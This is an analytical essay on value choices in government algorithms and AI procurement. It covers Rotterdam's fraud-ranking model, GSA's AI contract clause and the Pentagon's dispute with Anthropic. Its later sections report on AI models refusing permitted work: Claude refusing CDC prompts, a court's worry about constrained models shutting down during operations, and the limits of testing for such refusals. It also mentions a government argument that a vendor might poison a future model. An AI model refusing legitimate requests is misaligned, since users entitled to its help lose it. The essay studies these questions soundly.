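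The team first had to define what the model would predict. The records could not always prove intent, so the team chose to predict "unlawfulness", meaning that a person received more than they were entitled to, rather than fraud. A past case counted as unlawful if an investigation had led the city to reclaim money, or to end or adjust the benefit. An honest mistake therefore counted the same as a deception. As written, the rule covered any adjustment, including one that didn't lower the benefit.

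They also considered the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. The draft recommends keeping false alarms low because the city had few investigators and needed to use their time efficiently. This favoured innocent recipients, but the same reasoning would let a city with more investigators accept more false alarms. However, the draft does list reducing the burden on honest recipients as one of the project's aims elsewhere.

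The draft's main terms are efficiency, "hit rate" and business case. In a 2017 pilot, investigators re-examined 151 people with high scores and 101 chosen at random, without knowing who was in which group. They ended or reclaimed benefits for 40% of the first group and 31% of the second. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight. A gap as large as the one in benefits ended, 22.5% against 9%, would occur by chance much less often. The draft concludes that the model works, and estimates that 3,000 re-examinations a year would save about €2 million. At the pilot's rates, about 1,800 of the 3,000 people would have been re-examined without losing or having to repay benefits, roughly 290 fewer than with random selection.

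Managers in the benefits department owned the model and set some of its rules. But according to the draft, they gave limited direction because they had little experience of such projects, and many decisions fell to the project team. The team noticed worrying patterns. High scorers were more likely than others to have left welfare for work or study before anyone could investigate them (8% against 3%). Everyone in the high-scoring group already appeared in the city's fraud records, even if only because of a tip, and the team warned that the model could keep selecting the same people. The team suggested some improvements, and the enforcement department was interested but did not adopt them at the time.

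The city's privacy officer could have objected, but the team divided the project into phases to keep each request for approval as narrow as possible. In the first privacy assessment, the team answered "no" when asked whether the project used new technology, although the draft calls the same project the city's first successful use of advanced analytics. Recipients had less opportunity to object. *Gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that they could not properly see what part the algorithm had played in their invitation to a re-examination.

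The best evidence of unequal treatment comes from an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which obtained a later version of the model. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras et al., 2023) explains how the team tested the model's 315 inputs. They made copies of the training data that differed in only one respect, such as everyone being a man in one copy and a woman in the other, and compared the scores. People were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged when their Dutch was changed from good to poor. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. When the researchers combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

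These are differences in how suspicious the model rated people, not counts of people wrongly penalised. The city withheld the outcomes of past investigations, so Braun and colleagues could not test whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others. The training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, even though age affected the score more than any other input. Results also differed between versions of the model. In the 2017 pilot, women made up a smaller share of the high-scoring group than of the random group.

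Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's overall accuracy for Braun and colleagues, called it "essentially random guessing". The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than random selection. Both assessments can be roughly right, because a model that ranks most people badly may still find somewhat more unlawful cases at the top of its list than random selection would.

How much harm a flag did is also disputed. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *'Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers'* (2023), the city's executive told the council that a re-examination is a routine conversation and that nobody had therefore been wrongly labelled a fraudster. But the city had called the project "analytics benefit fraud". Braun and colleagues also reported that some referrals led to home visits in which investigators went through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

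The audit office drew public attention to the matter in April 2021, two years before the journalists published. It found that nobody could trace how the city had made its ethical choices, and warned that using low literacy as an input could bias the results. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations and stopped using the model that year. By mid-2023 it had also halted work on a successor. The Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit later advised against using several of the old inputs, including gender, postcode and low literacy. The council adopted rules for algorithms in 2022, and Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) proposed a revised version. According to the city's executive, however, there was nobody to compensate.

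### Which conditions each case meets

| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Fixed rules and deadlines | Yearly income divided by 26 | Machine learning |
| Who developed it | State agency and vendors | Government department | City staff, Accenture and a university |
| Did the options differ in whom they harmed? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did someone settle the choice under a technical or commercial description? | Probably, as an IT upgrade | Partly, as a budget saving | Largely, as efficiency and hit rates |
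| Did that description keep it from a body that would have considered it? | Possibly | No, officials hid the legal problem | Probably |
| Verdict | Possible relabelling | Mainly concealment | Probable relabelling |

Rotterdam is the clearest of the three cases because its council had already debated a similar system. In a letter to the council, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union and a civil rights group that opposed the model, recalled a July 2019 debate about SyRI, a national system that combined government data to find people who might be committing fraud. Rotterdam was using SyRI in two neighbourhoods. Most of the council wanted to continue, but the mayor ended the project because he doubted it was legal. A court in The Hague ruled against SyRI the following year.

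That majority suggests the council might have approved the city's own model too. But the case still counts as relabelling if the council would have considered the choice, and councillors evidently thought such systems worth debating, as politicians in Amsterdam did when that city later developed one openly. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI (deel 2)* reports that Rotterdam's council also asked for a second investigation after the 2021 audit. Councillors may have missed the model simply because nobody mentioned it to them, in which case how it was described mattered less.

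There is less evidence from Michigan. Levin's reaction shows that at least one federal legislator would have objected to automatic accusations, but he was responding to a 93% error rate. It is harder to know whether he or any state legislator would have considered a line about automated decisions in a plan for new software. The agency may also have seen the ten-day deadline as ordinary administration, much as Birch County's analyst saw the threshold.

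All three cases became well known because something went badly wrong. They can show how value choices are made without debate, but not how often this happens in systems that auditors and journalists don't examine.

### Whether opaque software was to blame

None of the three governments used a frontier model, and two relied largely on simple rules. The cases therefore give limited support to critics of automated government, who often blame the opacity of machine learning, meaning the difficulty of explaining why a model produced a particular score. Anyone who knew that Robodebt divided a year's income by 26 could see that it would misjudge people with irregular work. Government lawyers understood the method well enough to advise against it before the scheme began. In Michigan, an official needed no technical training to see that someone might miss a ten-day deadline for innocent reasons.

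Claimants still found these simple systems hard to understand because the agencies didn't explain them properly. Someone who receives a debt notice without the calculation behind it is no better able to understand the decision than someone flagged by a complex model. But an agency can fix this by printing the calculation on the notice, so the problem is a failure of administration rather than a limit of the technology.

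Rotterdam's model was harder to interpret. It combined 500 decision trees, and the draft report warns staff not to use the scores for further analysis because they are difficult to read. A caseworker could not have explained to a recipient why she ranked 400th rather than 4,000th. But the team had written its definition of unlawfulness in ordinary Dutch, and the list of inputs named language skills and gender. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that the city could have identified the biases before it used the model by examining those categories in light of the Dutch welfare system's history.

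Someone had to run the model, not just read the list, to learn that poor Dutch made a flag 2.2 times as likely. The city's code already included a script to test whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but the script did not test for language. The city confirmed to Braun and colleagues that it had never used the script.

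## What government contracts decide about a model's behaviour

Rotterdam had its model's code and could have run the bias test at any time. A public body that buys access to a frontier model usually gets neither the code nor the weights, so what it can check or change depends on its settings and its contract. Many of its decisions about those settings and contract terms are alignment-relevant choices, meaning they affect what aims or limits an AI system acts on, who can correct it, or how people catch its errors.

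### Setting up an agent

Suppose the imaginary city buys an agent for its benefits office that reads tenants' letters, looks up payroll records and drafts decisions. Someone first has to choose the underlying model. Vendors usually sell several, and a small model may cost far less than the best one but misread more letters. The city may be able to stay for some months on the version it tested. Otherwise the vendor will move the agent to each new version, which might interpret the same letter differently.

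An administrator can write the system prompt in an afternoon, as a page of ordinary English. A single sentence instructing the agent to treat a claim as unsupported whenever a tenant hadn't replied within ten days would bring back Michigan's rule.

Refusals are harder for the city to control. A refusal can come from the model's training, a separate filter or the system prompt, and the city writes only the system prompt. If an investigator asks the agent to search tenants' social media for signs of an undeclared partner, a refusal protects privacy but may let some fraud continue. People who agree about how much fraud the searches would find could still disagree about whether the agent should run them.

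The city also decides which other software the agent can use and which steps need a person's approval. An agent that can only read payroll records does less harm when it makes a mistake than one that can suspend a payment. Requiring approval helps only if the approver has time to check each case. A supervisor who spends an eight-hour day approving 200 letters has 2.4 minutes for each, which may not be enough to open the file.

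Logs of what the agent read and did could help a tenant's lawyer work out why a payment stopped. They would also hold a lot of private information and let managers watch how each caseworker uses the agent, so the city has to weigh these interests when it decides how long to keep the logs and who may read them. The city also needs to know when the vendor changes the agent. With a month's notice and the old model still running, staff could give both versions the same 100 letters and compare the results, but if notice comes after the change, they can only look for mistakes.

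Security staff have good reasons to care about permissions, logs and updates, which makes it easy for everyone else to leave these settings to them. But in a security review they mainly check whether someone could misuse the agent or steal its data, so an agent that suspends payments on flimsy evidence can still pass.

### Rules that come with the model

Vendors train their models to follow rules of behaviour, so a city that buys a model also gets the vendor's rules. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models.

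The Model Spec ranks instructions in what OpenAI calls a chain of command. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the organisation that built the application, then the user's. If the city has told its chatbot to discuss only how to apply for the rent benefit, and a tenant asks how to appeal against a decision, the model should decline because the city's instruction outranks the tenant's request. A shop would want the same ranking, because otherwise customers could talk its chatbot into giving them discounts. In a benefits office, though, the ranking decides whether the government or a citizen prevails when they want different things from the model.

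Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, limits such an instruction. Whatever the organisation using Claude has told it, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can look for help elsewhere. The tenant still wouldn't learn how to appeal, but would know to ask someone else. A fraud investigator might dislike this rule, because a suspect could use it to learn which subjects the chatbot avoids.

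A city can't amend OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, and models don't always follow them. Publication is still an advantage, because any council member could read the Model Spec before voting on a contract, whereas nobody outside the vendor could read the formula behind COMPAS. The buyer should also check that the document covers the product, because Anthropic's constitution is for its general-access models, and the company has noted that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

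### What a dollar does to scrutiny

Many US agencies got their first frontier models for almost nothing. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, and in 2025 it started OneGov, a programme to make government-wide deals directly with technology companies. That August, OpenAI offered federal agencies a business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic followed with its own $1 offer, and Google asked for 47 cents. The Claude offer, by then priced at $1 per user, was to run until 31 October 2026 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

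At $1 per user, an agency with 10,000 employees would pay $10,000. Federal staff can generally make purchases of up to $15,000 without seeking competing quotes, so the agency could buy the tool for every employee this way. The price doesn't exempt the agency from security checks or from the federal rules on high-impact uses of AI. A low price also lets staff try a model before the agency depends on it. But, as with small purchases in US cities, it gives senior officials little reason to examine the purchase closely.

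Under the later deals, agencies pay for what they use. In September 2026 GSA announced a 50% discount on OpenAI's charges for tokens, the short pieces of text that vendors count to measure use of their models. There is no access fee or minimum order. Suppose each of the agency's 10,000 employees uses 100,000 tokens a day for 250 days a year, at an invented list price of $4 per million. The agency would use 250 billion tokens and pay $500,000 after the discount, which its finance office would notice.

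When an agency pays for a model by usage, its finance office would probably ask how to reduce the bill. The agency could switch to a cheaper version of the model, have the agent read only the first two pages of each letter, or stop using a second model to check the first one's work. Each change saves money but may lead to more mistakes in claimants' cases. Metered prices therefore draw attention to the model, but as a question of cost. GSA itself credits OneGov with savings of about $1.68 billion.

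Central negotiation can also improve scrutiny. A team at GSA has more bargaining power than a single agency or the imaginary city, which could use the OpenAI deal because it is open to state, local and tribal governments. The deal includes GSA's AI terms, so buyers who would never have drafted a clause about model updates can get one, but they also get whatever value choices GSA has written into it.

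### One clause in three versions

GSA spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause for these purchases, numbered 552.239-7001. It released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares that draft with the revised version GSA published on 17 June. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, describe the final text, which took effect on 19 October.

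| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Only the purposes and scope of the contract or order | No reported return to the March wording |
| Refusals | None based on the vendor's "discretionary policies" | Rule removed | No reported return of the rule |
| Neutrality and truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | Contractor must "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" at accurate and objective answers |
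| Government tests | At any time, with no duty to disclose the methods | Disclosure only if the government cites biased AI when acting against the contractor | Tests remain, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Notice of weaker guardrails | Within seven days of identifying the change | Same, with some leeway for emergencies | Within seven days |
| AI inside office software | Covered | Common commercial products exempt | Covered where the model is a material feature |
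| Contractor's liability for the cost of removing a model | Reasonable costs, if it breached the principles | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the order |

The first two rows would have affected models' behaviour most directly. Suppose a vendor's usage policy forbids tracking individuals through social media, and a federal benefits investigator asks for this in a case where it is lawful. Under the March draft, the licence would have covered the request, and the vendor could not have relied on its own policy to refuse. Another paragraph gave the clause priority over the vendor's terms. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, describes this as overriding vendors' safety policies.

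But under the same paragraph, vendors would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights. Whether the investigator could run the surveillance search could therefore have depended on a technical choice, namely how the vendor had enforced its policy. The vendor would have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked the search, but it could have kept a refusal trained into the model itself. A vendor that wanted to keep its limits would have had a reason to move them from filters into training, where customers find them harder to inspect or adjust.

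The March draft would have let the agency and contractor agree to change the licence and the rule on refusals for a particular order, but not the Unbiased AI Principles. The June draft dropped that option and required a contracting officer's written permission for any adjustment.

Many contractors don't make the models they sell. Baker Botts gives the example of a company with 200 employees that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to answer for the developer of the AI model its tool uses, although it had only clicked "accept" on that developer's standard terms and could not negotiate them. The final clause still makes the main contractor responsible, but the standard for checking subcontractors is "best efforts". The clause still overrides any vendor terms that conflict with it. But it no longer includes the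 March licence, so a usage policy that forbids some lawful use is much less likely to conflict with it.

The seven-day notice applies when a material change increases bias, weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes its answers worse. Such notice would have helped the imaginary city, whose vendor mentioned the new ranking only in its release notes. In the March draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change, so an agency could have used the altered model for a week or more before hearing about it. A change that makes a model refuse more often is covered only if it counts as making the model's answers worse, and a vendor may not accept that it does.

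Advance notice of a model change is more useful if the agency can also test the new version. The March draft asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a new version before it replaced the old one, for 30 days if the change was major and 15 days if it was minor. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post for private buyers, Zava (2026) reports that the final clause still combines notice with access to the new version and testing by the buyer, and recommends copying that structure. An agency still has to find people to run the tests and decide which differences matter.

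The low price of a OneGov deal also limits how much a contractor can owe under the clause. If an agency buys 10,000 licences at $1 each and later ends the order because the contractor broke the rules, the 25% cap limits the contractor's share of the removal costs to $2,500, far less than the cost of moving 10,000 people to another system. The final clause still lets the government suspend a model at any time, which is probably the more effective threat to a vendor that hopes for later, larger sales.

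The change in scope affects software that agencies don't think of as AI. The June draft left out models inside common commercial products, much like the federal memo that exempts word processors with AI features. The final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It would probably have applied to the update that summarises tenants' letters if a federal benefits office had received that update and had the clause in its contract.

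### Where the neutrality rule came from

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", which the order illustrates with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

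In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-26-04 on how agencies should apply the order. Much of the memo concerns disclosure. Agencies should at least obtain from the vendor a usage policy, a written description of the model and its limits, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They can ask for more about training, testing and system prompts where a use calls for it. A council that wanted to examine a model's values would need much the same documents.

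There is a good case for the principles. OpenAI and Anthropic decide how their models discuss politics, history and sex, and no voter chose either company. Civil servants may rely on a model's account of the facts, so the government has a legitimate interest in whether its developer has put a cause ahead of accuracy. The order mentions an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, which is a clear failure if someone wanted to know what they looked like. The order applies only to what the government buys. Mulligan and Bamberger complained that agencies let vendors make policy through design, and here an elected president openly took back a design choice.

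It is much harder to say what neutrality requires. An order that names one side's doctrine as its example of dogma is a doubtful guide to being nonpartisan. Suppose a caseworker asks a model to summarise how a ranking tool performed, and the model adds, unprompted, that the tool flagged migrant mothers far more often than single men. One official might consider this an important finding and another call it unsolicited ideological content. If the vendor trains the model to omit such remarks, a third official could fairly complain that its summaries are no longer truthful.

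Contractors would also find it difficult to guarantee that a model always follows the principles. If an agency's staff send a model a million prompts a month and one answer in a thousand is arguably slanted, there are 1,000 possible breaches a month. The June draft required contractors to "ensure" compliance and banned bias introduced through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and other settings. The software industry group BSA asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts, to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed ones, and to recognise that customers share responsibility for a model's answers. The last request is reasonable when the customer writes the system prompt.

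GSA partly met these critics' objections. The final clause drops the list of principles and the ban on encoding partisan or ideological judgements, but keeps most of the language about accuracy. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, who directs the study of procurement law at George Washington University, welcomes the change as a sign of how unworkable the requirement was. But contractors must still supply, on request, their methods of testing for compliance with the "unbiased AI principles". Agencies can still find those principles in the executive order, which remains in force.

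Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the government should test models for bias but that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that even the phrase "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" left officials some room to put political pressure on vendors, though less than before. The risk is hard to measure in advance, because a vendor that fears losing federal sales may change its model before anyone asks it to.

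### Whether GSA relabelled the choice

The clause's title gives some reason to suspect relabelling. Federal contractors already know a "Basic Safeguarding" clause on cybersecurity, so anyone who saw those words on a list of updates could easily have sent the AI clause to the security team. In June GSA changed the title to "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", which is even more clearly about data. Yet Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), an alert from another law firm, describes that draft as also creating requirements for intellectual property and "ethical artificial intelligence (AI) development".

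GSA also issued the first draft through an obscure process that a benefits lawyer would have had little reason to watch. GSA's Multiple Award Schedule is a catalogue of contracts that agencies can order from. GSA updates the standard terms in periodic "refreshes" and then applies them to existing contracts in bulk. It put the March draft into Refresh 31 and allowed two weeks for comments. The Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade association, addressed its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) to a contract specialist at a GSA email address.

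GSA then adopted the final text as a class deviation, an authorised departure from its acquisition regulation that it can use before formal rulemaking. It did so by updating RGO-2026-01, a memo it had issued in January to simplify the regulation. In the January version, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, GSA's senior procurement executive, Koses (2026), described such changes as making the regulation more concise and promised a full comment period later. Koses also wrote that the agency did not expect to publish marked-up changes and encouraged people to compare the texts with AI tools. The final clause does not mention that GSA had earlier proposed to forbid refusals.

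GSA's public explanation of its revisions was similarly bland. A spokesperson told Will that the changes would reduce duplicated compliance work, clarify definitions and "improve commercial workability". Those may well be GSA's reasons. But whether a vendor may refuse a lawful government request is a question of power as well as workability, and GSA's explanation does not address it.

By contrast, the March draft openly referred to "ideological dogmas", named DEI, and stated its rule on refusals in one plain sentence. Law firms soon pointed out what it would do. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* connected it with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over "all lawful purposes". GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported later in March that GSA had postponed the clause and extended the comment deadline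 to 3 April.

GSA announced the next round in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, where people outside contracting are more likely to look. *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) gave the public almost seven weeks, until 3 August, to comment and announced listening sessions. It also stated that GSA might proceed by deviation, formal rulemaking or both. More than 75 comments arrived over the summer. GSA had dropped the licence and the rule on refusals after the first round, and it dropped the duty to "ensure" neutrality after the second.

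Most of the commenters named in the coverage sell to the government or represent those who do. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with serious objections, and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, commented in both rounds, as did the Coalition for Government Procurement. The Coalition's August letter, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), appears under the name Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement. ACT commented on behalf of small technology firms in *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026).

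The civil society groups EFF, CDT, EPIC and Upturn, which works on technology and justice, also took part, sending a joint letter that criticised the Unbiased AI Principles. Nobody in Will's reports speaks for benefit claimants or for the caseworkers who would use the models, although some of the less prominent comments may have come from them. Their apparent absence probably affected what people discussed. Nvidia argued that a company's duties should depend on whether it handles government data, and the final clause limits subcontractors' duties in much the same way. Tillipman proposed a test for deciding which information about the government's use of AI needs protection, and GSA adopted a similar one. A claimants' group might have asked for public notice when a model's guardrails weaken, but the clause requires notice only to the government.

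The GSA clause as a whole does not meet the definition of relabelling. It settled value choices under a title about safeguarding data, but the title did not keep the public from considering them. Contractors and civil liberties groups found the choices, argued about them and got several changed. Nothing suggests that the title kept Congress from taking an interest either. The March draft came closer to the definition, and might have met it if its readers had been less alert. GSA has promised another comment period before it makes the clause permanent, though by then many contracts will contain it. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA planned to add it to the schedule on 6 November.

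The remaining value choices are less visible. Someone in the government has to write the tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and decide whether the remark about migrant mothers passes. That person may be a data scientist assigned to build an automated benchmark, and nothing in the published descriptions of the clause requires the government to show the questions to an elected official or the public. Under the June draft, the government had to reveal its methods only if it cited biased AI as its reason for acting against a contractor. If a vendor adjusted its model after a poor result, the agency would have no need to act and could keep the test private.

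## The dispute over "any lawful use" of Claude

GSA dropped its proposed "any lawful Government purpose" licence after one round of comments, but the Pentagon had already adopted a similar term. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. The term lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the vendor's usage policy prohibits. Anthropic refused to accept it for two uses of Claude, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

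### How the negotiations broke down

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute mostly from uncontested facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for an attack and launch the weapon.

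That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept these two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If an agency lawfully holds files on a million Americans and an analyst can read 100 a day, reading them all would take 40 analysts about a year. A model might do it overnight, which would remove a practical limit on surveillance without any change in the law.

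Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If all such surveillance is illegal, Anthropic's ban on it would have restricted the Pentagon little more than the law already did. If Amodei was right about gaps in the law, "any lawful use" would permit some of what the company wanted to prevent. Their public statements suggest the two sides disagreed more about whether a company could forbid these uses than about the uses themselves.

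Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company.

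According to *Judge* (Huamani, 2026), OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later. Lin's order gives few details of the deal, but she mentions a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on. Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though an angry memo from a rival is poor evidence of what the contract contains. If the deal followed Hegseth's January directive, it allows any lawful use, and any further limits would have to come from the way OpenAI's models behave.

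### One supplier, two statutes

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. The company had to challenge one designation in a federal trial court, and chose the one in San Francisco. Challenges to the other designation go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
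| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the court reviewed | The designation, Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Result | Judgment for Anthropic, 27 August | Judgment for the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |

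### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions, and the government then had to show that it would have taken them anyway.

The Pentagon had praised Claude for two years while the restrictions were in force, and had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. It recorded no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation also complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

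Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, because it could have corrected a basic mistake. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" some future version. Lin answered that many other software vendors could do that too, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

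Lin read "adversary" and "subvert" in the statute as referring to covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had openly stated its terms. The law also requires serious consideration of milder measures, and she found no sign that Hegseth had given it. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here."

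Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to change vendors. The Pentagon was already doing so, and a government lawyer said it intended to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on Claude's behavior as well as the contract. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the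 "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing important operations to fail.

The majority did not think Anthropic had to intend harm. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains the reasoning. The judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, so the test was what Anthropic does, not why. This is sensible, because when a model refuses a request during a battle, the soldiers relying on it go without its help, however admirable the reason.

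On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found no due process violation, because the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and its reasons, then given it a fair chance to object. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice when national security is urgently at stake.

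Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her view, Congress wrote the law to deal with "nefarious actors" who use deception. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as saying that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

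The wording of the statute partly supports each side. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, which suggests that Congress had similar misconduct in mind. But Congress applied "maliciously" to only one item on that list, when it could have applied it to all of them.

Henderson's worry about the consequences is harder to answer. She pointed out that, on the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" its product. That might include a vendor of ordinary software that is licensed for 500 users and locks out the 501st. The Secretary would still have to find that excluding the vendor was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. This requirement is a safeguard only if courts are willing to question the finding, and the majority said that such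 judgements deserve more deference.

### How two courts could disagree

The different statutes explain part of the disagreement. One covers "any person" who manipulates a product, while the other covers an "adversary" who subverts one. A company that openly insists on its terms could fit the first description without fitting the second. Lin was also reviewing much broader actions. Trump's order covered agencies with no military role, and the government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Those measures look more like punishment than a decision about the Pentagon's own suppliers does.

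But both courts also ruled on free speech and due process, and they reached opposite conclusions about the same events. Lin thought arguing over a contract could be protected speech, and that the government's own words showed it had acted because of that speech. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic would not sign.

They also gave different weight to Claude's refusals. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Lin saw this as an ordinary technical fault, but someone planning a military operation could reasonably be less reassured by a fix that came after the refusal.

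Testing may not find every such refusal in advance. If a model wrongly refuses one military request in 10,000, the Pentagon could try 5,000 typical requests and still have about a 61% chance of seeing no refusal. At a hearing in July, according to Huamani, government lawyers argued that models are too large and opaque to evaluate the way the Pentagon evaluates hardware. This is a good argument for caution about every frontier model but a weaker one for singling out Anthropic, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

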